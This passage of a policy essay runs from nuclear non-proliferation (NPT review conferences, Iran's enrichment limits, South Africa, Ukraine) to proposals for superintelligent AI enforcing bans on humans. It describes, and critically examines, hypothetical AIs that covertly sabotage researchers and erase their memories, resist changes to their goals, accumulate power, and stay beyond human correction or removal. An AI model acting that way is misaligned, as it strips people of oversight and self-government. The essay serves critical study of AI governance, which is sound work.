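The remaining forum is a review conference, normally held every five years, which works by consensus. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that diplomats from 130 states met in New York for four weeks and agreed on no final document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the eight-page draft on 22 May because he saw no consensus. One paragraph would have declared that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the American delegation insisted on keeping that language. The Iranians rejected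 it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on their inspected nuclear sites.

This was the third failure in a row. Russia blocked agreement in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops occupied. The United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on the same Middle Eastern zone that had helped win agreement to make the treaty permanent twenty years earlier. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. That might produce more agreed documents, but it would also exclude the disputes in which members most want the treaty to protect them. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong, since members' obligations have not changed.

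### How Iran's enrichment limits worked

Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the two. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90 percent. Reactor fuel is closer to bomb material than those percentages make it look. At 3.67 percent, only about 26 atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, so the centrifuges have already removed four-fifths of the uranium-238.

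Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). If F kilograms of uranium go in and P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste come out, the work is P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f). Here p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)). If a plant leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste, enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, which is reactor grade, takes about 73 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The usual published figure is 70 percent. The share is about 92 percent at 20 percent enrichment and about 98 percent at 60 percent enrichment.

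A limit just below weapons grade would give almost no warning. Negotiators instead think in terms of breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it stopped observing its limits. American officials put Iran's at two to three months before the 2015 deal, and wanted at least a year. In that deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the five recognised nuclear states and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

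| What the deal limited | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | up to nearly 20% | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium gas | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | about 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | under way | none | 15 years |

The Iran nuclear deal needed several limits at once, because a cap on centrifuges alone could have left Iran much closer to a bomb's worth of uranium. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is about 28 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium, which takes roughly 5,400 separative work units (SWU) to make from natural uranium. Iran's basic centrifuge does a little under one SWU a year, so the 5,060 the deal allowed do about 4,550. Starting with the permitted 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas would save Iran some 950 SWU, leaving about a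 year's work. With the stockpile Iran had before the deal, the same centrifuges could have finished in less than four months.

Breakout time doesn't include the months or more that engineers would need to turn the uranium into a weapon, and it holds only if the country has no secret plant. Partly to guard against a secret plant, inspectors were to watch centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25.

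American critics attacked the expiry dates most of all. President Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero in the deal's thirteenth to fifteenth years, as Iran brought in better centrifuges. The dates were essential to Iran because they meant it would eventually have the same rights as any other NPT member. A sunset clause like this gives the guarantor time to build trust or find a better arrangement, but the deal didn't last long enough to test whether that would work.

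### Iran after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. European governments wanted to save the deal but could not protect companies trading with Iran from American penalties. Iran waited a year and then exceeded the limits in steps. In July 2019 its stockpile of enriched uranium passed 300 kilograms and its enrichment level passed 3.67 percent. It reached 20 percent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 percent that April.

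In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a twelve-day war. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the attacks began on 13 June (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). About 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched a little further, so Iran had enough for about ten. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions.

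The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the new war also damaged nuclear facilities. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) dates the ceasefire to 8 April and a memorandum between the two governments to 18 June.

Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) transcribes that memorandum as an American official read it to reporters. In it, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed that Iran's enriched uranium should at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment to a final deal, so the memorandum had no equivalent of the 3.67 percent limit. Negotiators missed their 17 August deadline. In early December the Iranian foreign minister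 was still offering talks based on the memorandum, while a naval commander was promising to break the American blockade.

Nobody outside Iran can now confirm how much uranium it is enriching, if any. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Al-Monitor's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The IAEA has never inspected another plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, and is increasingly concerned about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iranian officials told the agency that inspections of the bombed sites could not resume while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). They also reaffirmed their safeguards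 obligations. Inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian uranium. Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Iran was still in the NPT in late November 2026. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports on a September bill to withdraw. The Egyptian site Vetogate (2026) quoted another lawmaker, who said that senior officials had decided against withdrawal. He argued that Iran should leave only once it had a weapon, and that even debating the question could be harmful. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that lawmakers were still debating withdrawal in November. The head of parliament's security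 committee then said that members would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership chose to leave, according to *Fars* (2026) in the Russian parliamentary newspaper Парламентская газета.

The lawmaker identified a weakness in Article X. A state must give three months' notice before it withdraws, which warns other states. If it does not yet have a weapon, it is exposed to attack during the period when withdrawing was supposed to make it safer.

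### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white minority government made six uranium bombs in secret, mostly during the 1980s. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, had engineers dismantle them along with a partly built seventh. The country joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993. IAEA inspectors then checked the production records and found no sign of missing bomb material.

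De Klerk explained that the threat had gone. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia was becoming independent and the Soviet Union was in decline. The government also wanted to end its isolation. Many observers suspect that it also did not want to hand the bomb to the incoming black majority government. Nobody forced this ceiling on de Klerk, though most South Africans could not vote for the government that chose it.

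South Africa gained a good deal by giving up its bombs. It recovered its standing in nuclear trade and diplomacy, and its diplomats helped to broker the 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It lost little, because the bombs had been meant largely to bring Western powers in on its side in a crisis, and no crisis came. It also kept some ability to reverse its choice, because it held on to the bombs' highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection. It used some of the uranium to make medical isotopes and resisted American requests to give up the rest.

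### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, on paper the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukraine had factories that built missiles but no plant for making warheads or enriching uranium for them.

In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on a staged exchange. Over the first ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine power-station fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States helped pay for the dismantling. That December Ukraine joined the NPT, and in Budapest the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect its borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

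The Budapest Memorandum was much weaker than a military alliance. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The signatories promised to seek help from the Security Council only if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. For any other breach they promised to consult one another. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for those consultations, and the Russian foreign minister did not attend. Russia invaded the rest of the country in February 2022.

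The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the warheads. Working nuclear weapons would probably have made Ukraine harder to invade, but it would have had to get round the Russian codes and maintain ageing warheads without the factories to replace them, while nearly bankrupt and at odds with both Washington and Moscow. Russia might also have attacked during the attempt. A stronger promise was perhaps the better alternative, though nobody was offering one in 1994. The assurances Ukraine did receive had some value, since its diplomats used them to press for the Western arms that have helped the country survive.

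### When a guarantor breaks its word

International law gives a state that accepts a nuclear ceiling very little help in getting the nuclear states to disarm. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, brought cases at the International Court of Justice accusing the nuclear states of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, and in 2016 the court dismissed all three because it found no legal dispute between the parties. The vote in the British case was tied, and the court's president broke the tie. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear state has joined it.

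A capped state can respond faster by dropping its own commitments, but doing so can provoke an attack. The 2015 deal recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would entitle it to stop keeping some or all of its commitments, and Iran later did so. Washington, one of the deal's guarantors, restored its sanctions within six months of leaving the deal, while Iran took until 2021 to enrich uranium to 60 percent and still had no bomb when it was attacked. A long breakout time reassures the guarantor, but it also leaves the capped state with no quick response if the guarantor cheats.

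A state that accepts a nuclear ceiling can also keep the means to build a bomb later. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium separated from reactor fuel, much of it stored in Britain and France, and could probably build a bomb sooner than almost any other non-nuclear state. Its government says the plutonium is for power stations. Japan's main protection is still its American alliance, but the possibility of a Japanese bomb gives Washington another reason to keep that alliance credible.

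Exchanging concessions in instalments also helps, as long as each side still has something the other wants. In 1994 Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads if Russia had stopped sending fuel. By the summer of 1996 it had nothing left to withhold, although the promise about its borders was meant to last indefinitely. A people that accepts a ceiling by making a one-time sacrifice in return for a permanent promise should expect to lose its bargaining power while it still depends on that promise.

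### Is the nuclear analogy useful for AI?

Many proposals for controlling artificial intelligence copy nuclear institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear governance for AI. Some proposals would create an IAEA for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would let a few states have advanced AI while restricting how they use it and sharing the benefits.

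Critics of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI object that nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses across the whole economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI research, and progress is too fast for slow institutions. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has settled the matter. Baker, one of the writers Hatz covers, replies that checking compliance could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on physical inputs such as chips. Others in the review answer that chips give off no radiation and that a released model can spread in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

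Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that it gives researchers a language for thinking about deterrence and helps them see what to avoid. In the late 1940s, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as a way to lock in the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will see AI proposals that preserve one country's advantage in the same way. They add that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers felt vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hatz thinks the history also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered giving up their monopolies.

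This defence is persuasive about particular episodes but a little too generous to the analogy as a whole. If similarities and differences both count as lessons, no evidence could show that the comparison was a bad one, so it has to be judged case by case. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt nuclear deterrence to propose that rival powers could deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it requires. Iran is a discouraging precedent. The bombing wrecked its enrichment plants but also left the IAEA unable to say where 440 kilograms of uranium was, and a copy of an AI model would be easier to hide.

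The critics' point about general use matters most for what states would lose under a ceiling. A country without nuclear weapons can still have reactors and medical isotopes, so the drafters of the NPT could offer peaceful use under Article IV as compensation. This was possible because enrichment can be measured, and negotiators can argue about what level to allow. AI has no agreed scale on which useful systems come early and dangerous ones late, so a limit low enough to give a year's warning before the dangerous ones might also rule out much of what people want from AI.

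## What ceilings might a superintelligent AI enforce on humans?

Human inspectors would struggle to police AI because they have no agreed scale for how dangerous a system is. A superintelligence might not need one, since it could watch what people were building and judge when they were getting too close to a dangerous system. Max Tegmark imagines a "Gatekeeper" that stops people from building a second superintelligence and otherwise leaves them alone. Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" would run the world for up to 200 years while people decided what they wanted to build next. A newer proposal on the online forum LessWrong would set aside a galaxy without AGI for anyone who wanted to live there.

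Tegmark lists the Gatekeeper among twelve possible futures but does not recommend it. Goertzel argues for his AI nanny, although he admits the idea irritates him. The galaxy proposal puts the chance of a good outcome of that kind below one percent.

### Tegmark's Gatekeeper

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a pleasant future in which robots do almost all the work, people have abolished property, and everyone receives a guaranteed income. But people keep improving their machines, and one may eventually become a superintelligence and take over. They could guard against that by building a superintelligence called the Gatekeeper before any other appeared. Tegmark credits the idea to his friend and fellow physicist Anthony Aguirre.

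The builders would have to fix the Gatekeeper AI's goal firmly enough that it kept the goal while rewriting itself to be far more intelligent. The Gatekeeper would then look for attempts to build a rival, using the least intrusive surveillance that worked. It might begin by spreading ideas that praised human self-determination. If some researchers continued, it could discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work. They might never find out, because it could use microscopic machines to erase their progress from their computers and their brains.

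Tegmark calls erasing researchers' work and their memory of it the least disruptive way to stop them. This is an odd measure of disruption, because the Gatekeeper in this example seems to count only the interference that people can detect. A researcher who has lost a year's work and her memory of it notices less than one who finds her laboratory locked, yet most people would prefer the locked laboratory. An instruction to interfere as little as possible therefore has to specify what counts as interference.

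Tegmark expects some religious people to support a Gatekeeper because they object to building machines with godlike powers, although a Gatekeeper would itself be such a machine. Other supporters might value it for keeping people in charge of their own future. But it would act only to stop humans from building a rival, so it would not prevent great suffering or even human extinction.

Tegmark's one-line summary of the Gatekeeper scenario, which Conn reprints, ends with technological progress "forever stymied", even though people in it can have robots almost as intelligent as themselves and can merge their bodies with machines. Tegmark thinks a superintelligence could discover technologies that humans would never reach unaided, so a ban on superintelligence also rules out those technologies. The ban is permanent because the Gatekeeper's goal has no end date and nobody is strong enough to remove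 the Gatekeeper. If settling other star systems required a superintelligence's help, humanity would be stuck in the Solar System, where the warming Sun will boil Earth's oceans in about a billion years.

The summary is firmer than the chapter, where Tegmark attributes the complaint to critics and makes the point about space conditional. He also suggests that people under a Gatekeeper might stay in charge while life spread through the cosmos. "Stymied" would be accurate only if human researchers, helped by machines of nearly human ability, ran out of things they could discover.

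### Tegmark's 1984 and Reversion

In Tegmark's "1984" scenario, humans enforce the limit through a worldwide surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research and lasts for many millennia. Tegmark thinks a global totalitarian state is the only workable way for humanity to give up technology broadly, because any country that refused would grow rich and strong enough to take over the rest. His example is Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The Chinese had invented gunpowder but had developed firearms less aggressively than the Europeans.

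Such a state could watch people far more closely than earlier dictatorships. A former officer of the Stasi, the East German secret police, recalled that he could spy on only forty phones at a time, so adding one person meant dropping another. A modern government could record every call, email, web search and card payment, and follow everyone through their phones and cameras that recognise faces. AI well short of human level could then search the records for troublemakers.

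Governments have kept the number of nuclear states to nine without a totalitarian state to enforce the limit, which gives some reason to doubt that only such a state could enforce a ban on superintelligence. But limits on nuclear weapons can survive a few failures, while a single hidden project might be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

In "1984", humans operate the system that enforces the limit, but nobody can change or challenge the rules. There is no dictator, and people keep one another in check through the surveillance technology. Officials have also deleted the idea of superintelligence from the historical record, so most people don't know what they are missing.

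The Amish inspired Tegmark's "Reversion" scenario, though it differs greatly from their way of life. In the story that opens his book, a team called the Omegas builds a superintelligent AI, Prometheus, and uses it to take over the world. In "Reversion", a propaganda campaign then praises the simple farming life of 1,500 years ago. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows anything about science or technology. Robots empty the cities and tear them down. They give the survivors land, teach them early medieval farming, fishing and hunting, and stop anyone who tries to write down or rebuild modern technology. Once people have forgotten that technology, the robots dismantle one another, and the last ones destroy themselves and Prometheus in a nuclear explosion.

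The survivors in "Reversion" can't reconsider their limits, as an Amish district can reconsider a machine every six months, because they don't know that there is anything to reconsider. Unlike the other scenarios, "Reversion" needs no permanent overseer. Once the robots are gone, nothing forbids modern technology, and people lack it only because they don't know how to make it, as medieval Europeans lacked antibiotics. The drawback is that the limit weakens over time. It gives humanity more than a thousand years in Tegmark's story, but he doubts that it could last indefinitely, and people with medieval tools would have no defence if a large asteroid struck before then.

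### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny in 2011 as a way to postpone the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the result. He thought people could build human-level AI within a few decades but did not know how to make a vastly more intelligent one that would reliably respect their values. So he suggested stopping at an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes. He calls this "somewhat above the human level", but a gap that size could leave humans with as little say in what the AI does as apes have in what humans do.

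The nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, online and physical. It would control a huge force of robots and could reach into factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its designers would give it these goals:

- It should strongly resist changing its own goals.
- It should strongly resist any rapid change to its own intelligence.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
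- It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, water, housing and computers.
- It must stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving its other goals.
- It should strongly resist doing anything whose result a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance.
- It must keep an open mind when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

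The ban on threatening technologies would cover anything that interfered with the nanny, whereas a Gatekeeper forbids one thing. The ban might include encryption that blocked the nanny's surveillance or a drug that made people clever enough to outwit it. The nanny would decide what to ban, and the ban would change as human technology did. The goal about majorities offers some protection, but the nanny would also judge what a majority would have thought.

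Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. His list of goals doesn't quite fit the comparison, because his AI nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel would like people to be free afterwards to merge gradually with powerful AIs or to stay as they are. The 200-year limit guarantees neither option, because it ends one machine's rule without settling whether people will ever govern themselves again.

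His case for building the nanny has five premises. First, people cannot in practice halt the advance of technology. Second, as it advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. He asks readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people joining forces with terrorists. Third, humans will become less and less able to monitor these dangers and prevent disasters. Fourth, an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could reliably launch a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable.

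Goertzel points out that the first four premises are claims about facts and the fifth is a value judgement. Someone who accepted the first four but rejected the fifth could use the same argument for a permanent guardian. A year later, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) considered both kinds, one that delays the Singularity until people understand it better and one that holds it off "eternally". He was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if the Singularity failed to arrive in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be that people or machines had lost the motivation to bring it about. Goertzel offered the nanny as one plausible way this could happen.

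### The objections to a nanny

Some of the people who discussed the nanny with Goertzel before he published the article thought the research was too hard. He replied that a serious effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, might succeed in a couple of decades. But he admitted that turning an AI into a nanny would be easy only with the right design. He favoured systems with explicitly written goals, like the ones he worked on, and thought the job might be much harder if the designers poorly understood the machine's inner workings. Most of today's leading AI systems are closer to the harder case. They are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, and companies train them towards the behaviour they want but can't write the goals in directly.

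Others asked how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself. Goertzel replied that it would be significantly smarter than people, and compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. Asked whether it would need a world government, he said it would, "sort of". Either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now, or somebody would install the nanny without asking anyone else. Others worried that its builders might secretly program it to obey only them. He replied that the builders would be taking a personal risk, because people who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. An open, international and democratic project would be a better safeguard, but it would be missing if somebody installed the nanny without asking.

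Goertzel is least convincing on whether the nanny would turn into a dictator. He argues that power corrupts humans because of human psychology, and that a machine with fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. That is fair, but Steve Omohundro had already argued in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that an AI could seek power without being greedy, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and control. Goertzel dismisses this as mainly an evolutionary argument about AIs that compete with equals, and says the nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro's argument was mostly about rational planning, and a planner without rivals can still use more resources. An AI ordered to abolish disease and shortages everywhere would have many uses for them.

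If nobody has solved the hard problems after 200 years, Goertzel suggests launching the nanny again for another couple of centuries. If people learn how to make a safe superintelligence after only twenty years, they'll have to wait another 180, which he thinks is bearable because nobody will be dying in the meantime. This is stricter than his own list of goals, which says the nanny should hand over power "within" 200 years and so seems to permit an early handover. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw soon after people switch the nanny on, when they can no longer undo it.

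One reader of the article raised a problem that Goertzel had not covered. While some people design the nanny, others will be building AIs, and the nanny may not be the first or the strongest. It can prevent rivals only if it arrives before them, and the extra work of making it a good nanny would slow its builders down.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at an institute for research on safe superintelligence, raised a deeper objection in a 2012 paper. They suggested that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a safe superintelligence. If so, the fourth premise is false and the nanny saves little effort. Goertzel's partial answer is that an AI that never rewrites itself avoids the problem of keeping its goals stable through many rewritings, which he considers one of the hardest. But its designers would still have to give it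 the right goals at the start, and his own list requires it to understand what counts as an involuntary death, what a strong majority would oppose and when a critic is being thoughtful. If the nanny misunderstood any of these, people would have to persuade it of the mistake, because they could not overrule it. Goertzel concedes that it might even misinterpret the instruction to keep an open mind.

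### A galaxy without AGI

*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* is a LessWrong note by kh, who sometimes signs as Kaarel. It is for people who would let an AI "foom", or improve itself very rapidly into a superintelligence, and then govern permanently. In the note, kh argues that they are badly mistaken because humans would probably end up extinct or powerless. If these people go ahead anyway, kh asks them to ensure that every living person can choose to move to a world without AGI.

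That world would be a galaxy in which AI enforces a permanent ban on AGI and does nothing else. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the people there, and they probably shouldn't be able to see it either. One way to arrange this is to choose a galaxy so far away that the expansion of the universe hides everything outside it, which might mean keeping the settlers frozen for a very long time. They would wake on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible, with its institutions still working even though many of the people who used to run them had stayed behind. No AI would be allowed to manipulate anyone's choice about whether to go. Ideally, a version of each person from before AGI existed would make that choice.

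The enforcing AI would not intervene against any other danger, even if the settlers were about to kill themselves with an engineered germ, became fascists or ran a vast system of torture. It resembles the Gatekeeper in this respect, but kh has a reason for the restraint. People go there to live without AI influence, and kh worries that even well-meant help could change human life so much that people lost track of what they valued.

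kh also considers milder versions:

- The ban could last for 1,000 years, or 100. People would have had time to think by then, and the enforcer would not have to apply a definition of AGI to an endless future.
- A person could split into two copies, one of which moved to the galaxy while the other stayed behind.
- The settlers could start with some new technologies, or with textbooks of science and mathematics that would help them to invent their own.
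- The AI could prevent unwanted deaths, protect a democratic system or provide services that the settlers requested jointly.
- People could have many galaxies with different rules, and each person could design one and invite friends to send copies of themselves.

Giving a group of people their own galaxy would be less absurd than it sounds, at least by kh's estimate of about ten reachable galaxies for every living person. In any future that went well, kh thinks, each person would control at least a thousandth of an equal share of the universe's accessible resources. That is a hundredth of a galaxy, so a hundred people could pool their shares to get a whole one.

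kh lists two criticisms and largely accepts both. People who start such a process will not manage to keep the option open even if they try, and aiming for it will hardly change their chances. And if they did manage it, better options would probably be available too. kh still wants them to adopt the goal, mainly because it gives them something definite to check. An AI that writes thoughtful essays on ethics and behaves well in familiar situations has shown very little about whether it would protect a fragile human world for trillions of years. Anyone confident that a self-improving AI would be good for humanity ought to be confident that it could do this, and kh hopes that thinking the task through will make them less so.

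That works well as a test of optimism, but as a plan it depends on what kh doubts, since humans who could trust an AI to guard the galaxy could also trust it with much else.

A reader objected that humanity would break into a million or a billion galaxies according to how much AI each person could tolerate, and would lose its unity. This reader also wanted to protect people who prefer to avoid AI, but to keep them among other humans. Tegmark's book describes something similar in its "libertarian utopia", where humans live in zones that ban machines of human-level intelligence or above, while superintelligent machines occupy other parts of the same planet. The two sides coexist by respecting property rights. People in the zones could visit their neighbours and change their minds about avoiding AI, but they would depend on those far stronger neighbours to keep respecting the boundary.

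### What each would forbid, and who could leave

| Scenario | What it forbids | How it watches | Can people leave? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | a second superintelligence | as lightly as will work | no | never |
| 1984 | certain AI research | records of nearly everything people do | no | after many millennia, if at all |
| Reversion | all modern technology | robots at first, then nobody | no | when people rediscover the technology |
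| AI Nanny | whatever threatens its goals | worldwide surveillance, online and physical | no | within 200 years |
| AGI-free galaxy | AGI | kh doesn't say | people choose to enter, with no way back described | never, or after 100 or 1,000 years |

The galaxy is the only one that people would enter by choice, but it is also the hardest to leave. An Amish teenager can walk to the next town, but a settler's child could not see that the outside world existed. kh offers the choice to people alive now, and their descendants would have to live with the result. The shorter bans reduce this problem a little, because a child born in the ninety-ninth year of a hundred-year ban would live to see it end.

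A narrow ban can also require heavy surveillance. The Gatekeeper forbids the least, but its ban could become much harder to enforce if building a superintelligence took a thousand engineers and a power station at first, and one person could do it at home a few centuries later. That is the trend Goertzel's second premise describes. The least intrusive surveillance that worked would be a few inspections at the beginning and something close to "1984" by the end. Over a long enough period, an enforcer would have to either watch everyone or ban more, for example by keeping powerful computers out of people's hands, unless it could protect itself from rivals without knowing who was building them.

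### Why the enforcer must stay ahead

If people could outwit the AI enforcing the ban, it would not keep them from building a rival for long. kh concedes in a footnote that this AI would probably have to stay ahead of humanity in that galaxy for ever. "AGI-free" therefore means that AGI has no part in human life apart from the ban, though the galaxy would still contain an extremely capable AI.

A superintelligent AI could stay ahead of humans by improving itself or by holding them back. The Gatekeeper can improve itself, since its designers allow this as long as it keeps its goal. Goertzel's nanny mostly can't, because he gives it a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence. He also wants it to remain smarter and more powerful than any human for the whole 200 years, so it would have to stop people from becoming much more intelligent through drugs, genetic engineering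 or implants. Tegmark thinks his "protector god", an AI that looks after people in secret, might also slow human technology, to keep anyone from becoming advanced enough to detect it.

A ceiling on machines can thus also limit people. Someone who replaced parts of her brain with faster components, one at a time, might eventually be a superintelligence herself, and a guardian that ignored her would have failed. kh wants humans to be able to become vastly more intelligent if they do so slowly and carefully, with the AI deciding which steps are acceptable. But the faster people grew, the faster the AI would have to grow to keep its lead, so they could become far wiser than anyone alive today and still be no closer to supervising it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that such power need not be coercive, because an AI could have non-coercion as one of its aims, but the people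 under it would have no way to check that it still did.

Distance would also make a galaxy-wide ban harder to enforce. Tegmark calculates that a message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, which would feel like four months to a small AI that performed one operation every billionth of a second. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. The guardian of kh's galaxy could not refer hard cases to a headquarters, so each settled star would need its own copy with the power to act alone. The copies would have to interpret the ban the same way for as long as people lived there, without any of them drifting or rebelling. Tegmark's fictional Prometheus worries about controlling its own parts before it has left its laboratory.

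Human guarantors rarely have a lead as secure as a Gatekeeper's. North Korea built a bomb despite opposition from the five recognised nuclear powers, and Japan keeps enough plutonium and expertise to build one if the American alliance fails. People under a Gatekeeper could not keep a similar option, because the Gatekeeper exists to suppress the knowledge they would need to replace it.

This may be why two of the people behind these ideas would rather have humans enforce the limit. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* and the notes posted with it, kh argues that humanity should remain more capable than its machines by banning AGI and improving itself carefully. Aguirre, who first suggested the Gatekeeper to Tegmark, now wants humans to close the gates to AGI and superintelligence themselves. In the subtitle of a later essay, "Control Inversion", Aguirre warns that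 superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Goertzel would reply that governments won't hold back while their rivals press on, and he may be right. But human officials who enforced a ban badly would be easier to replace than a superintelligence, because they would be no cleverer than the people trying to remove them.

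## Is a people autonomous under a ceiling that someone else enforces?

People who can replace the officials enforcing a ban seem to govern themselves in a way that people under a superintelligence they cannot remove do not. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they mean different things by autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself and act on the decision, from political autonomy, which people have when others respect and heed their political decisions. A person may have one without the other, like a violinist who runs her own life in an occupied country, or a woman in an independent republic who has no say in whom she marries.

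### Two countries under the same ban

Two hypothetical island countries, Alder and Birch, are equally rich, and both ban building AGI. Alder's citizens adopted their ban in a referendum, their own inspectors enforce it, and they can repeal it in another referendum. In Birch, a superintelligent AI that nobody can remove set the ban and enforces it. The AI doesn't interfere with the country's courts, taxes or marriages. Thirty years later, most people in both countries want to allow a new medical system that might count as AGI. Alder's citizens can vote to allow it, but Birch's can only ask the AI for permission.

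If freedom depends on how many doors stand open, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin pictured it, the two countries are equally free, because the ban closes the same door in each. Joseph Raz, Philip Pettit and Jon Elster give different reasons to look beyond the number of open doors.

### What people can still choose

The legal philosopher Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life". Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out Raz's three conditions for autonomy. A person needs an adequate range of options, independence from coercion and manipulation, and mental abilities such as planning.

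Raz used two examples to explain what makes a range of options adequate. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to survive, but his choices are all trivial, such as whether to eat now or later. A woman on a desert island spends every moment escaping a fierce animal, so all her choices are about staying alive. Raz argued that both lack an adequate range of options and so are not autonomous.

By this standard people in Alder and Birch do well, since they can still become nurses, chemists or musicians. Raz cared more about the variety of options than their number. He wanted people to be able to use all the capacities that humans have an innate drive to use, including moving about, imagining things and occupying their minds. A ban on AGI hardly restricts these.

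In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall objects that this test is too easy to pass. He points out that the Old Order Amish pass it, yet he thinks their community "surely" fails to give its members an adequate range of options. He gives little argument for this, and an Amish farmer who tried cars at eighteen and gave them up might disagree.

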